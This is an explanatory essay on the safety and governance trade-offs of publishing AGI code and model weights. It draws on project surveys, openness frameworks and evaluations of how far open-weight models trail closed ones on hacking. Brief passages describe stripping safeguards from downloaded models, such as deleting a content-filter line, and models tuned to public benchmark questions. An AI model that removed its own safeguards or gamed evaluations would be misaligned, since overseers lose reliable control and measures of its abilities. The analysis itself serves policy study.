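# Open-source AGI code: does publishing it help or hinder safety and international governance?

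## What it means to publish the code of an AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people do. Companies, universities, state bodies and volunteer groups are trying to build it, and they differ in how much of their work they publish. Some publish their source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, for anyone to copy. Some publish a finished model but not the code used to build it. Others keep both on their own computers and sell access to the model. People who worry about accidents, misuse or the power of a few firms disagree about which practice is safest, and about what governments can still control once a system is public.

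### Whether AGI already exists

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) keeps that wording in its new count of projects. This definition specifies breadth but not a level of skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the level at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured in ten cognitive domains with tests adapted from human psychology. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

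Newer models have since brought bolder claims. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The researchers George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* are also divided over whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, finds Astra fast and useful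 but without a creative spark.

The dispute affects what anyone weighing publication can learn from past releases. If Agüera y Arcas is right, people have been downloading AGIs for years, and their experience is direct evidence of what happens when a developer publishes one. That experience is evidence only by analogy if Bach is right, and the analogy could fail once systems become more capable.

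### What a developer can publish

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training code feeds data through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference code uses the finished weights to turn a request into an answer. Agent code gives the model tools and a memory, and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. A developer can release any of these without the others.

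| What the developer publishes | What a stranger can do with it | What else the stranger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Train a model of the same design from scratch | Data, a great deal of compute (chips and electricity), know-how |
| Inference code | Run the model; see and remove its filters | The weights, and enough compute to run them |
| Agent code | Turn a model that answers questions into one that carries out tasks | A model, whether downloaded or rented |
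| Weights | Run the model, adapt it, strip out its safeguards | The network's design, inference code, modest compute |
| Training data | Study what the model learned from; train another | Training code and compute |
| Algorithms described in papers | Rebuild the method | Skill, time, data, compute, and the settings the paper leaves out |
| Safety methods | Apply them to another model; look for holes in them | A model to try them on |
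| Test results | Judge what the model can do and how it fails | Access to the model, to check them |
| Plans and goals | Prepare, object, or decide whether to trust the developer | Some reason to believe them |

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that weights are useless by themselves, but with the code that specifies the network's layers and connections, anyone can run the model cheaply or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. Missing inference code is a small obstacle, since a programmer can write a replacement or ask a chatbot for one. Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, are fragile because users can change the code. For example, a user could disable the content filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of its inference code.

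Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered papers less dangerous to share than code because a reader can seldom reconstruct the program from the description, especially the settings that the original team found by trial and error. Krakovna also noted that a developer can publish only part of the code. Publishing the objective function, which specifies what a system tries to maximise, would let the public check the system's aims without learning how it pursues them. Some of what a developer knows is never written down. Seger and colleagues list this tacit knowledge as a separate component, often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training an advanced model.

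Agent code, the software around a model, can greatly affect how well the model performs. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on puzzles in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. According to the AGI Society, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard agent code and 99.9%, using the same weights, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Someone who obtains a model without the best code around it may therefore have a much less capable system than the developer does, at least until someone writes equivalent code.

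Software is open-source when its developer releases the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may keep data private if they cannot lawfully share it, as with medical records. Few well-known models meet this definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describes checks in which volunteers passed Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and the Grok model from Elon Musk's company.

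Models like Llama 2 are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights, but usually not the training data or the full training code. Many writers call such models open-source. Seger and colleagues do so deliberately, arguing that criminals will ignore the licence, so their conclusions about "open-source" models refer to open-weight ones.

### Hand-written programs and trained networks

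A cognitive architecture is a program in which people have specified by hand how memory, attention, planning and reasoning work and how they pass information to each other. OpenCog, a project that Goertzel helped to found, is one example. When the source code is the whole system, publishing it gives anyone who downloads it what the developers have. The Open Source Initiative makes the same point about the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system: people wrote it, developers can read and change it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from the source. Many architectures also load a store of facts or learn from experience, and a group that publishes the code without this material withholds part of the system.

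Suppose a company publishes only the training code of a large language model. A stranger who downloads it still needs training data and compute to produce a model. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a first stage of training on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), then two more stages on smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples. In 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated that the compute for one frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) cost $10 million to $100 million, and they expected the cost to reach billions. A stranger who paid that much would probably end up with different weights from the company's, though perhaps equally good ones.

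That barrier falls over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that matching GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in June 2020 and about $450,000 in September 2022, as chips and algorithms improved. Training code that only a handful of companies can use at release therefore comes within reach of many more people later, though by then it no longer describes the best model.

When a developer publishes a model's code but withholds the weights, the weights can still leak quickly. Meta published the code for its first LLaMA model and gave the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had leaked the weights, and the public had a working model.

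The older debate about openness focused on code, which made sense because many people who called their work AGI before the 2020s were writing cognitive architectures. Krakovna warned in 2016 that if a developer released all the code required to run an AGI, anyone with enough computing power could start it up and nobody might be able to shut it down. The warning assumes that the released code is a complete program, so for a neural network it holds only if "all the code" includes the weights. The current debate is about weights because developers now release them and because the models are good. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), a British government institute found the most capable open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

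Evidence about publishing code largely applies to publishing weights, and vice versa, when an argument depends on copying. Both spread easily, and a developer cannot recall either. The evidence carries over much less when an argument depends on reading. Open-source software improves partly because strangers inspect the source, find mistakes and send in corrections. Nobody can read billions of weights in that way, and Seger and colleagues add that repairs to a model are often neither straightforward nor certain to reach the people already using it.

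Misuse of downloaded weights is weak evidence about the danger of releasing training code alone, since most people who would misuse a model cannot afford to train one. It is much better evidence about the danger of publishing a hand-written AGI, whose code, like downloaded weights, would be ready to run.

Publishing training code affects competition between developers differently from publishing weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that if all developers have the same algorithms or source code, the main remaining differences between them are compute and data. Published weights give a rival a ready-to-use model built with another developer's compute and data, but not the method for building its successor. Published training code gives the rival that method, but the rival still needs compute and data to train a model.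 Evidence about whether open-weight models have intensified the race therefore doesn't settle what publishing training code would do.

### Degrees of openness

Under Bostrom's demanding working definition, a developer is open if it releases all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, continuously and as promptly as practicable, and publishes freely about the algorithms and ideas from its research. The definition does not include model weights. Companies now commonly release a finished model without saying how they made it, and they would hardly count as open in this sense.

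Bostrom did not think the definition captured everything. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning that a developer can be open to different degrees about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Openness also has no obvious maximum. Bostrom remarked that even the most open laboratory of 2017 could have gone further by putting webcams in its offices so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings.

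The separation matters because his verdicts differ. He thought openness about safety techniques was plainly good as long as it did not reveal too much else, and openness about goals was generally welcome. He was far more doubtful about openness in code and science. Asking whether AGI developers should be "open" therefore combines several questions that may have different answers.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out the steps between fully closed and fully open as six levels of access, with examples from the years 2018 to 2022:

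1. **Fully closed.** Only the developer's own staff can use or study the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google DeepMind's language model Gopher was closed in this way, though publicly announced.
2. **Staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and watches for trouble in between. OpenAI brought out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
3. **Hosted.** The model stays on the developer's servers and users type requests into a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
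4. **Programming interface.** Users' own software sends requests to the model, and the developer may let them fine-tune it. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 like this.
5. **Downloadable.** Users run the model on their own machines, while the developer withholds some components, often the training data.
6. **Fully open.** Everything is public, documentation included. BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together, is an example.

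At several of these levels, a developer can also choose who gets access, which is called gating. At more open levels, outsiders can examine a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over it.

The steps between levels differ in size. At the third and fourth levels, where the model is called closed, the developer can watch how customers use the system, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. At the fifth it can do none of these things, and as Seger and colleagues put it, there is no "undo" function. The second level is a schedule for release that can end at any of the other levels, sometimes earlier than planned. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked twelve days later. A single scale also cannot show that some components of a model are public while others are secret. Eiras and colleagues rate each component separately, so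 a developer that publishes its weights but not its data gets a different description from one that does the reverse.

### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

"Should AGI code be public?" can mean either "should this developer publish?" or "should a rule require or forbid developers to publish?" Bostrom distinguishes these questions because the economic effects can differ. A law or strong professional norm that pushed every developer towards openness would reduce the profit each could expect from a new idea, so some might invest less in research. If one laboratory chooses to publish for altruistic reasons, the others keep the same legal rights, so its choice is more likely to speed up progress. However, Bostrom cites an economic model in which a philanthropist's free inventions crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

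The answers can also differ on safety. A person might consistently hold that a developer with a dangerous model should keep the weights private and still oppose a law requiring this, because it would restrict harmless projects or because developers abroad would ignore it. Someone else could just as consistently favour a rule that all developers share their code, while advising a careful laboratory not to publish first and hand its work to secretive rivals. Developers also have their own reasons to publish, such as prestige and recruiting researchers who want their names on papers, but these have no bearing on whether publication is good for the world.

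Much of the writing on release is addressed to developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) classes the schemes of Solaiman and of Seger and colleagues as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead. This classification is a little unfair to Seger and colleagues, who doubted that developers would restrain themselves voluntarily and asked governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. Krakovna suggested a middle course, in which the leading companies would agree on joint guidelines for what to share, without a law behind them. Krakovna conceded that outsiders would struggle to verify how much technical information a company was sharing, and that they would find secrecy as hard to enforce as openness.

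## How many AGI projects publish their code, and where they are

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project and record which ones publish code. Baum found 45 projects in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 2020, and slightly under half of those had some source code online. These counts are good evidence about the older tradition of AGI research, with its small teams and cognitive architectures, but much weaker evidence about neural networks, which now dominate the field and which Fitzgerald and colleagues mostly left out.

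### How the surveys counted

Baum drew the 2017 list from eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches. Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a website where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They searched in English, mostly between June and September 2020, and relied on what projects had made public. They counted a project as active if it had shown any sign of activity since the start of 2018, so the list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber closed in 2020. They set aside 39 others that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

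Each project then fell into one of three categories: "yes" if anyone could download source code, "restricted" if the project supplied it on request, and "no" otherwise. Any code related to the project's AGI work was enough for a "yes", even if it was old or only a small part of the whole. Unrelated code did not count, so the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent each got a "no" although both had published other software. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, got a "yes" for code on GitHub, although its AGI platform required an account. OpenAI got a "yes" in the same year that it began to offer GPT-3 only through a programming interface. A "yes" therefore doesn't guarantee that an outsider could run or rebuild the system.

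Projects classed as "restricted" limited access in different ways. The LIDA project at the University of Memphis, which developed a cognitive architecture, asked people to register and sold licences for commercial use. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge begun in 1984, had an open version from 2001 to 2017 and required a licence after that.

| Set of projects | Public code | Code on request | No code |
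|---|---|---|---|
| 45 projects in the 2017 survey | 25 (56%) | 3 (7%) | 17 (38%) |
| 70 projects active in 2017, after the wider search of 2020 | 32 (46%) | 3 (4%) | 35 (50%) |
| 72 projects active in 2020 | 33 (46%) | 5 (7%) | 34 (47%) |

The share of AGI projects that publish code was 46% in both 2017 and 2020, once projects missed by the 2017 survey are counted. Baum wrote in 2017 that most projects published code, and Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote in 2020 that about half did. Both statements were fair, but they differ because the 2020 search was wider, not because the field had become more secretive. The wider search found 25 more projects that were already active in 2017, and only 7 of them (28%) published code. Among the 33 projects that appear in both surveys, only the Swiss company NNAISENSE changed category, from "no" to "yes".

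Most of the projects new to the second survey were private companies, which Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect of keeping their code private for commercial reasons. They also infer from the flat trend that the debate about what AI researchers ought to publish had not yet affected AGI projects much. That is plausible, but the survey used only three categories, so a laboratory that stopped publishing its best work but left its old code online would still have counted as a "yes".

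### Who published in 2020

Academic projects published their code most often (11 of 15), compared with 14 of the 39 at private companies. Code was public for four of the six nonprofit projects, two of the six at publicly traded companies, and five of the seven that belonged to no institution, most of them one person's work on GitHub. A few projects belonged to two categories and are counted in both.

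By this measure, the biggest projects were at least as open as the rest. Four had roughly fifty or more full-time staff. Blue Brain (a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain), DeepMind and OpenAI had some code online, and the Human Brain Project, a European consortium, provided it on request. The survey also found nine projects with military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. All seven in the United States shared code, five publicly and two on request. The other two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and published none.

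Some projects explained their decisions about sharing code. Universal access to AGI research was a goal of both SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI programs, and MARAGI, a hobbyist's framework for robots. The Indian company DeepBrainz had the same goal, though its GitHub page for the relevant project contained no code. The Human Brain Project worried that armed forces might misuse open code. Cyc offered limited access to attract customers.

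The 72 projects were led from 23 countries and had a presence in 37. The United States had 32 projects, China five and Britain four. Twenty projects worked in more than one country, and six of those worked in both the United States and China. Seventeen of the 32 American projects had public code. He4o, one programmer's work on GitHub, was the only one of the five Chinese projects that did. The other four belonged to Baidu, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

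These figures show where a project's leaders and official partners are, not where the people who use its code are. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not try to count countries that contributed to AGI research only through public code, and they thought there might be many. They say open code "complicates the political geography" of AGI, which matters for any treaty that relies on most projects being in a few allied countries.

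The survey also recorded each project's approach to AGI safety. "Active" projects had dedicated safety work, "moderate" ones acknowledged the issue without such work, and "dismissive" ones argued that the worry was mistaken. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not compare these positions with the projects' openness, but readers can do so using the survey's entries for individual projects.

| Position on AGI safety | Public code (33 projects) | Code on request (5) | No code (34) |
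|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Dismissive | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No stated position found | 14 | 2 | 22 |

Of the projects with public code, 30% were active on safety, compared with 15% of those without. Three of the four projects that dismissed safety concerns also published their code, including Numenta, whose founder, Jeff Hawkins, did not see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. So projects that published code were more likely to have a stated opinion about safety, whether they were working on it or dismissing it.

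The table supports few further conclusions, because the numbers are small and a project that publishes a lot online gives a surveyor more chances to find a sentence about safety. The standard for "active" was also low. The company Susaro met it by promising unprecedented safety, although its leader had called AGI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. OpenCog met it partly by expecting its AGI to behave more ethically than any human being. Still, nearly half of the open projects had at least acknowledged the risks, which is evidence against the idea that people who publish their code have never thought about them.

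### The neural networks that the surveys left out

Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that did only deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to examine individually, and including them would have shown only that a lot of people were doing deep learning. Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning could ever produce AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included DeepMind and OpenAI, which named AGI as their aim, but excluded Google Brain as a narrow AI project, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

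The exclusion was reasonable in 2020, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the real landscape would differ substantially from the one they described. That warning has proved right, since the systems people now call AGI, rightly or wrongly, are large language models and the agents built on them. The 46% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of today's most capable AI is public.

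The survey also searched seven large technology companies for AGI projects and found none. Two of them, Alibaba and Amazon, have since become important publishers of model weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three Chinese companies that now publish some of the most capable models, are not among the 72 projects. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist when the survey was done.

### Who publishes now, and what they withhold

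Some of the older projects kept trying to build AGI in the open. The best known is OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel leads and whose code anyone can download. OpenCog was in the early stages of a redesign called Hyperon when Fitzgerald and colleagues surveyed it. Goertzel also leads SingularityNET, which launched in 2017, uses OpenCog's technology, and publishes its own code. It plans to let many separate AI programs trade services over a blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls, and hopes that general intelligence will emerge from their cooperation.

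Neither project is among the leaders in current rankings of open models. In late 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo at the top of its comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, followed by Tencent's Hy4 and InclusionAI's Ling 3.2 Flash. All four are trained networks, and their developers have far more compute than the typical project of 2020, which had a handful of staff.

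In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) sorts today's publishers into two groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) release weights. A smaller group also releases the training data and code. It includes the nonprofits EleutherAI and Ai2, the company Hugging Face, and the community project Marin. NVIDIA falls in between because it publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

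The great majority of the better-known releases are weights-only. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. As an example of a complete release, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Such releases come mostly from public bodies, nonprofits and volunteers, while the models near the frontier come from companies that withhold their training data and code.

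Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, is an example of what such a company releases. At first, people could use the model only through Moonshot, which had promised the weights by 27 July. Clark reported in *Import AI 465* that a research paper would come with them. Anyone may download the model, but with 2.8 trillion parameters it is too large for an ordinary computer to hold in memory. An outsider with enough hardware can run and alter the finished system and read a description of how Moonshot built it, but does not get the material needed to build it again.

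The surveys' three categories would not capture these differences. DeepSeek would get a "yes" for publishing the code that runs its models, and Ai2 would get the same answer for releasing everything. OpenAI would probably get a "yes" too, because it published the weights of one model family, gpt-oss, in August 2025, although it keeps its best models private. A census of AGI projects today would have to record separately whether each component is published, and whether the published model is the developer's best.

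### How far open models are behind

The most capable models are closed, so how much a public release matters depends partly on how far it trails them. Researchers usually measure this gap in time, by looking up when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to releases since 2024. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

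Averages over more models are close to this. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The difference in score is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. It put the lag at about 4.4 months, with closed models able to handle tasks roughly 1.7 times as long.

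The most detailed study is on hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that these models are four to seven months behind. The estimate is based on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

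In the other test, the model had to plan and carry out a simulated attack on a company's computer network on its own. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The upper figure of seven months therefore describes only the best open model, and a typical one is further behind on long tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer such simulations.

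AISI's tests have other limits. They cover only hacking. The testers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The comparison also predates GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Most importantly, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same timetable.

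UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, soon after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the newest frontier models, an early indication that open-weight models had not yet caught up. The Decoder reported that it still beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models.

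Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Clark suspected this of Kimi K3, which scored very well on standard tests but seemed brittle elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Moonshot, but the difference between public and secret tests also suggests such tuning and doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

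The gap has narrowed for hacking but apparently not for general ability. AISI had measured a hacking gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so four to seven months is a real narrowing. For general ability, Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, slightly less than its average for 2026. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, Kimi K3 brought open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which implies that they had fallen back in between. The gap seems to widen when a closed laboratory makes a leap and shrink when an open developer catches up, rather than close steadily.

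The open models are often cheaper. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 and GLM-5.2 an average of $6.12 on tasks that both could always solve. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks for which Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A lag of some months may matter little to customers whose work an open model can already do.

All these delays concern what people can run. An outsider who wanted to build a comparable system would be much further behind.

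### From American universities to Chinese companies

In 2020, about half of the AGI projects with public code were led from the United States. Today, the leading publishers of model weights are mostly Chinese. In a September opinion article, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) named Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models at the time.

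The timeline in Lambert's lecture shows how quickly important open-weight releases shifted to Chinese developers. All four entries for 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral. In 2024, two of the four were DeepSeek's. In 2025, five of the six were Chinese, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. The four entries for 2026, through August, are three GLM models and Kimi K3, all Chinese.

The comparison with 2020 is loose, because the surveys counted projects that published any code, whereas Lambert's timeline includes only influential models. American groups still publish, including Ai2, EleutherAI and NVIDIA, and Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had just returned to open weights. But the publishers of the strongest models have changed. In 2020, the Chinese technology companies in the survey kept their AGI code private, and the only public Chinese project was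 a hobbyist's. By late 2026, Tencent had one of the four highest-scoring open-weight models.

The American position in open-weight models has improved since Hedlin wrote. Amazon's Ergo was the second-ranked open-weight model by December, although by Raschka's measure it trailed the best closed models by nearly twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The most capable models are still closed and American, so the US government can try to influence them by dealing mainly with companies under its own laws. But most of the strongest models that anyone can download come from companies subject to Chinese law.

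## The case for releasing AGI code

The American companies that own the most capable models decide who may use them. Advocates of public code think such control would be far too dangerous if the model were an AGI. They argue that a company, government or small group that alone had AGI could dominate everyone else, so the code should belong to all. They also expect outsiders to find flaws in public code and defenders to benefit from it, but their argument about power doesn't depend on either claim.

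### Why nobody should hold AGI alone

Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that whoever controls AGI could use it maliciously in "a power play". Rulers and company heads now depend on many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Someone with the only AGI could replace much of that labour with copies of a program. Publishing the code would end that monopoly, and no later owner or government could take the code back. People who fear misuse see this permanence as a danger, but it is an advantage if the aim is to prevent a monopoly.

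Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 to guard against misuse of AI by making it widely available. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, he said the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no person or small group could have "AI superpower". According to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), OpenAI's website said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" and that the organisation would not need to make money.

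Neither statement mentions code. A company could distribute AI broadly by selling cheap access to a model on its own servers, but it could still cut anyone off. Musk's reasoning therefore supports publishing the system itself, or at least having several independent suppliers. The word "safely" allowed OpenAI to withhold its best models, as it later did.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) had already made a more detailed case in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, explaining why they were building OpenCog in public. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and had more faith in the collective intelligence of many contributors. They called their preference for openness intuitive and said they would not try to argue for it rigorously.

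Goertzel and Pitt argue that careful groups working in secret often fail to keep control, in reply to the objection that such a group would be safer with AGI than the whole world. Someone may subvert the leadership, outsiders may use force, or a member may defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. If they are right, a secret AGI may end up with whoever steals it rather than stay with the careful group.

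Goertzel and Pitt accept that terrorists could take public code and develop their own version. They are somewhat reassured that terrorist groups have made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet. They suggest that people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working systems. They admit that nobody can measure how much protection this lack of skill gives. It would probably give less against a finished AGI, which needs little engineering to run and could supply some of the missing skill itself.

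They also assume that somebody will build AGI anyway. They think governments are unlikely to ban it, because its benefits will be obvious and no clear test separates AGI from ordinary AI. So they advise building it early, before computing infrastructure allows people with little concern for ethics to "rush ahead with brute force approaches". Companies with enormous amounts of compute now lead, and OpenCog has no head start over them. This argument for a small open project is therefore much weaker now, whatever one thinks of those companies' ethics.

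Goertzel was not the only early advocate. A page on his website points to a petition for transparent AI and to a paper on open-source AI that the researcher Bill Hibbard wrote for the first AGI conference in 2008. In a more recent interview, for Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Dr. Ben Goertzel Discusses*, Goertzel discussed how commercial incentives at large technology companies drive innovation while limiting true AGI research.

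Eiras and colleagues support open-sourcing neural networks, and want developers to publish models together with their training and evaluation data. They argue that open-sourcing AGI would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because more people could work on technical alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend), it would be harder for a single actor to upset the balance of power, and people could develop decentralised ways to coordinate. They also expect openness to reduce cultural bias and social manipulation. They call the debate about AGI highly speculative, and state in a disclaimer that the 25 co-authors do not all agree on every point.

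Eiras and colleagues want the law to punish misuse instead of restricting open development. Developers would be liable for what others did with a model only if they had built it to encourage misuse. This could work against fraudsters, whom courts can punish. It offers less protection against concentration of power, because a government or company that had used AGI to become dominant would be very hard to punish.

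### Access and legitimacy

Most people live in countries without a frontier developer. If a hospital or ministry in one of them depends on a hosted model, the foreign company that runs it can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or end the service, and the company's government may be able to order it to do so. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad. Its users can keep running the version they have tested and adapt it to their own language and laws without asking permission.

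Fitzgerald and colleagues write that open code makes AGI research "accessible to anyone anywhere in the world". They regard this as a problem for policy, but it is what advocates of access want.

Some governments can get a model without an open release. Eiras and colleagues describe Allam, an Arabic language model that Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed with NVIDIA. The authority kept it closed and offered the public only a test version. A rich state can commission its own model, so the argument from access is strongest for countries that cannot afford to. Those countries are also likely to be short of the hardware and skilled staff needed to run a large model. Bostrom similarly says that free software in general may benefit technically sophisticated users most.

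Releasing the code also has humanitarian appeal, because copying software costs almost nothing and free copies let useful techniques spread quickly. Bostrom argues that, with almost 1% of the world's population dying each year, even a slightly earlier arrival of advanced AI would matter a great deal to people alive now if it could greatly reduce the death rate. However, he expects openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. People who care equally about future generations also have less reason to hurry, because an accident could destroy those generations' future.

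The argument from legitimacy is that people whose lives AGI will change should have a say in it. Bostrom describes supporters of direct democracy who think the stakes are too high for "a bunch of AI programmers, tech CEOs, or government insiders" to decide. He contrasts them with technocrats, who fear that wide public debate would produce more argument than understanding, as they think happened with genetically modified crops in Europe.

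People who download a model's code can use and change their copy, but they have little say in what the developer builds next. To debate that decision, the public mostly needs to know the developer's plans, goals and test results, which a company can publish without releasing any code. Seger and colleagues counted wider influence over AI among the benefits of open release, but they also looked for ways to achieve it without releasing the most dangerous models.

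Goertzel and Pitt suggest a more ambitious way to include people, in which an AGI's values would come from a "coherent blended volition". This combines many people's views so that each party still recognises enough of what it cares about, unlike an average, which might satisfy nobody. More people could take part in an open project than in a secret one, but the volunteers who write its code would not be a fair sample of humanity.

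Publishing AGI code can also raise a legitimacy problem, because the developer makes an irreversible decision for everyone, including people who would have voted against it. If legitimacy requires consent, the developer should seek consent before publishing the code as well as before keeping it secret.

### If compute decides who is strong

Bostrom agrees that openness would make it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. But he argues that developers using the same code would still have different amounts of compute. Money can buy compute and governments can control it to some extent, so power after the arrival of AGI would tend to go to people and states that were already wealthy or politically powerful.

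Musk's hope that everyone would have "AI powers" looks much weaker given unequal access to computing power. A state with a hundred data centres could run far more copies of the same code than a person with a laptop, and run them faster. This is already a problem with Kimi K3, which is public but too large to run on an ordinary computer.

Even so, publishing the code might leave power less concentrated than secrecy would, since secrecy would let a group that made a breakthrough keep it to itself. Bostrom points out that compute is fairly widely distributed, including between countries, while a breakthrough in algorithms may happen suddenly and in one place. He thinks a single company or small group is more likely to make a critical breakthrough than to gain a comparable advantage by controlling most of the world's compute.

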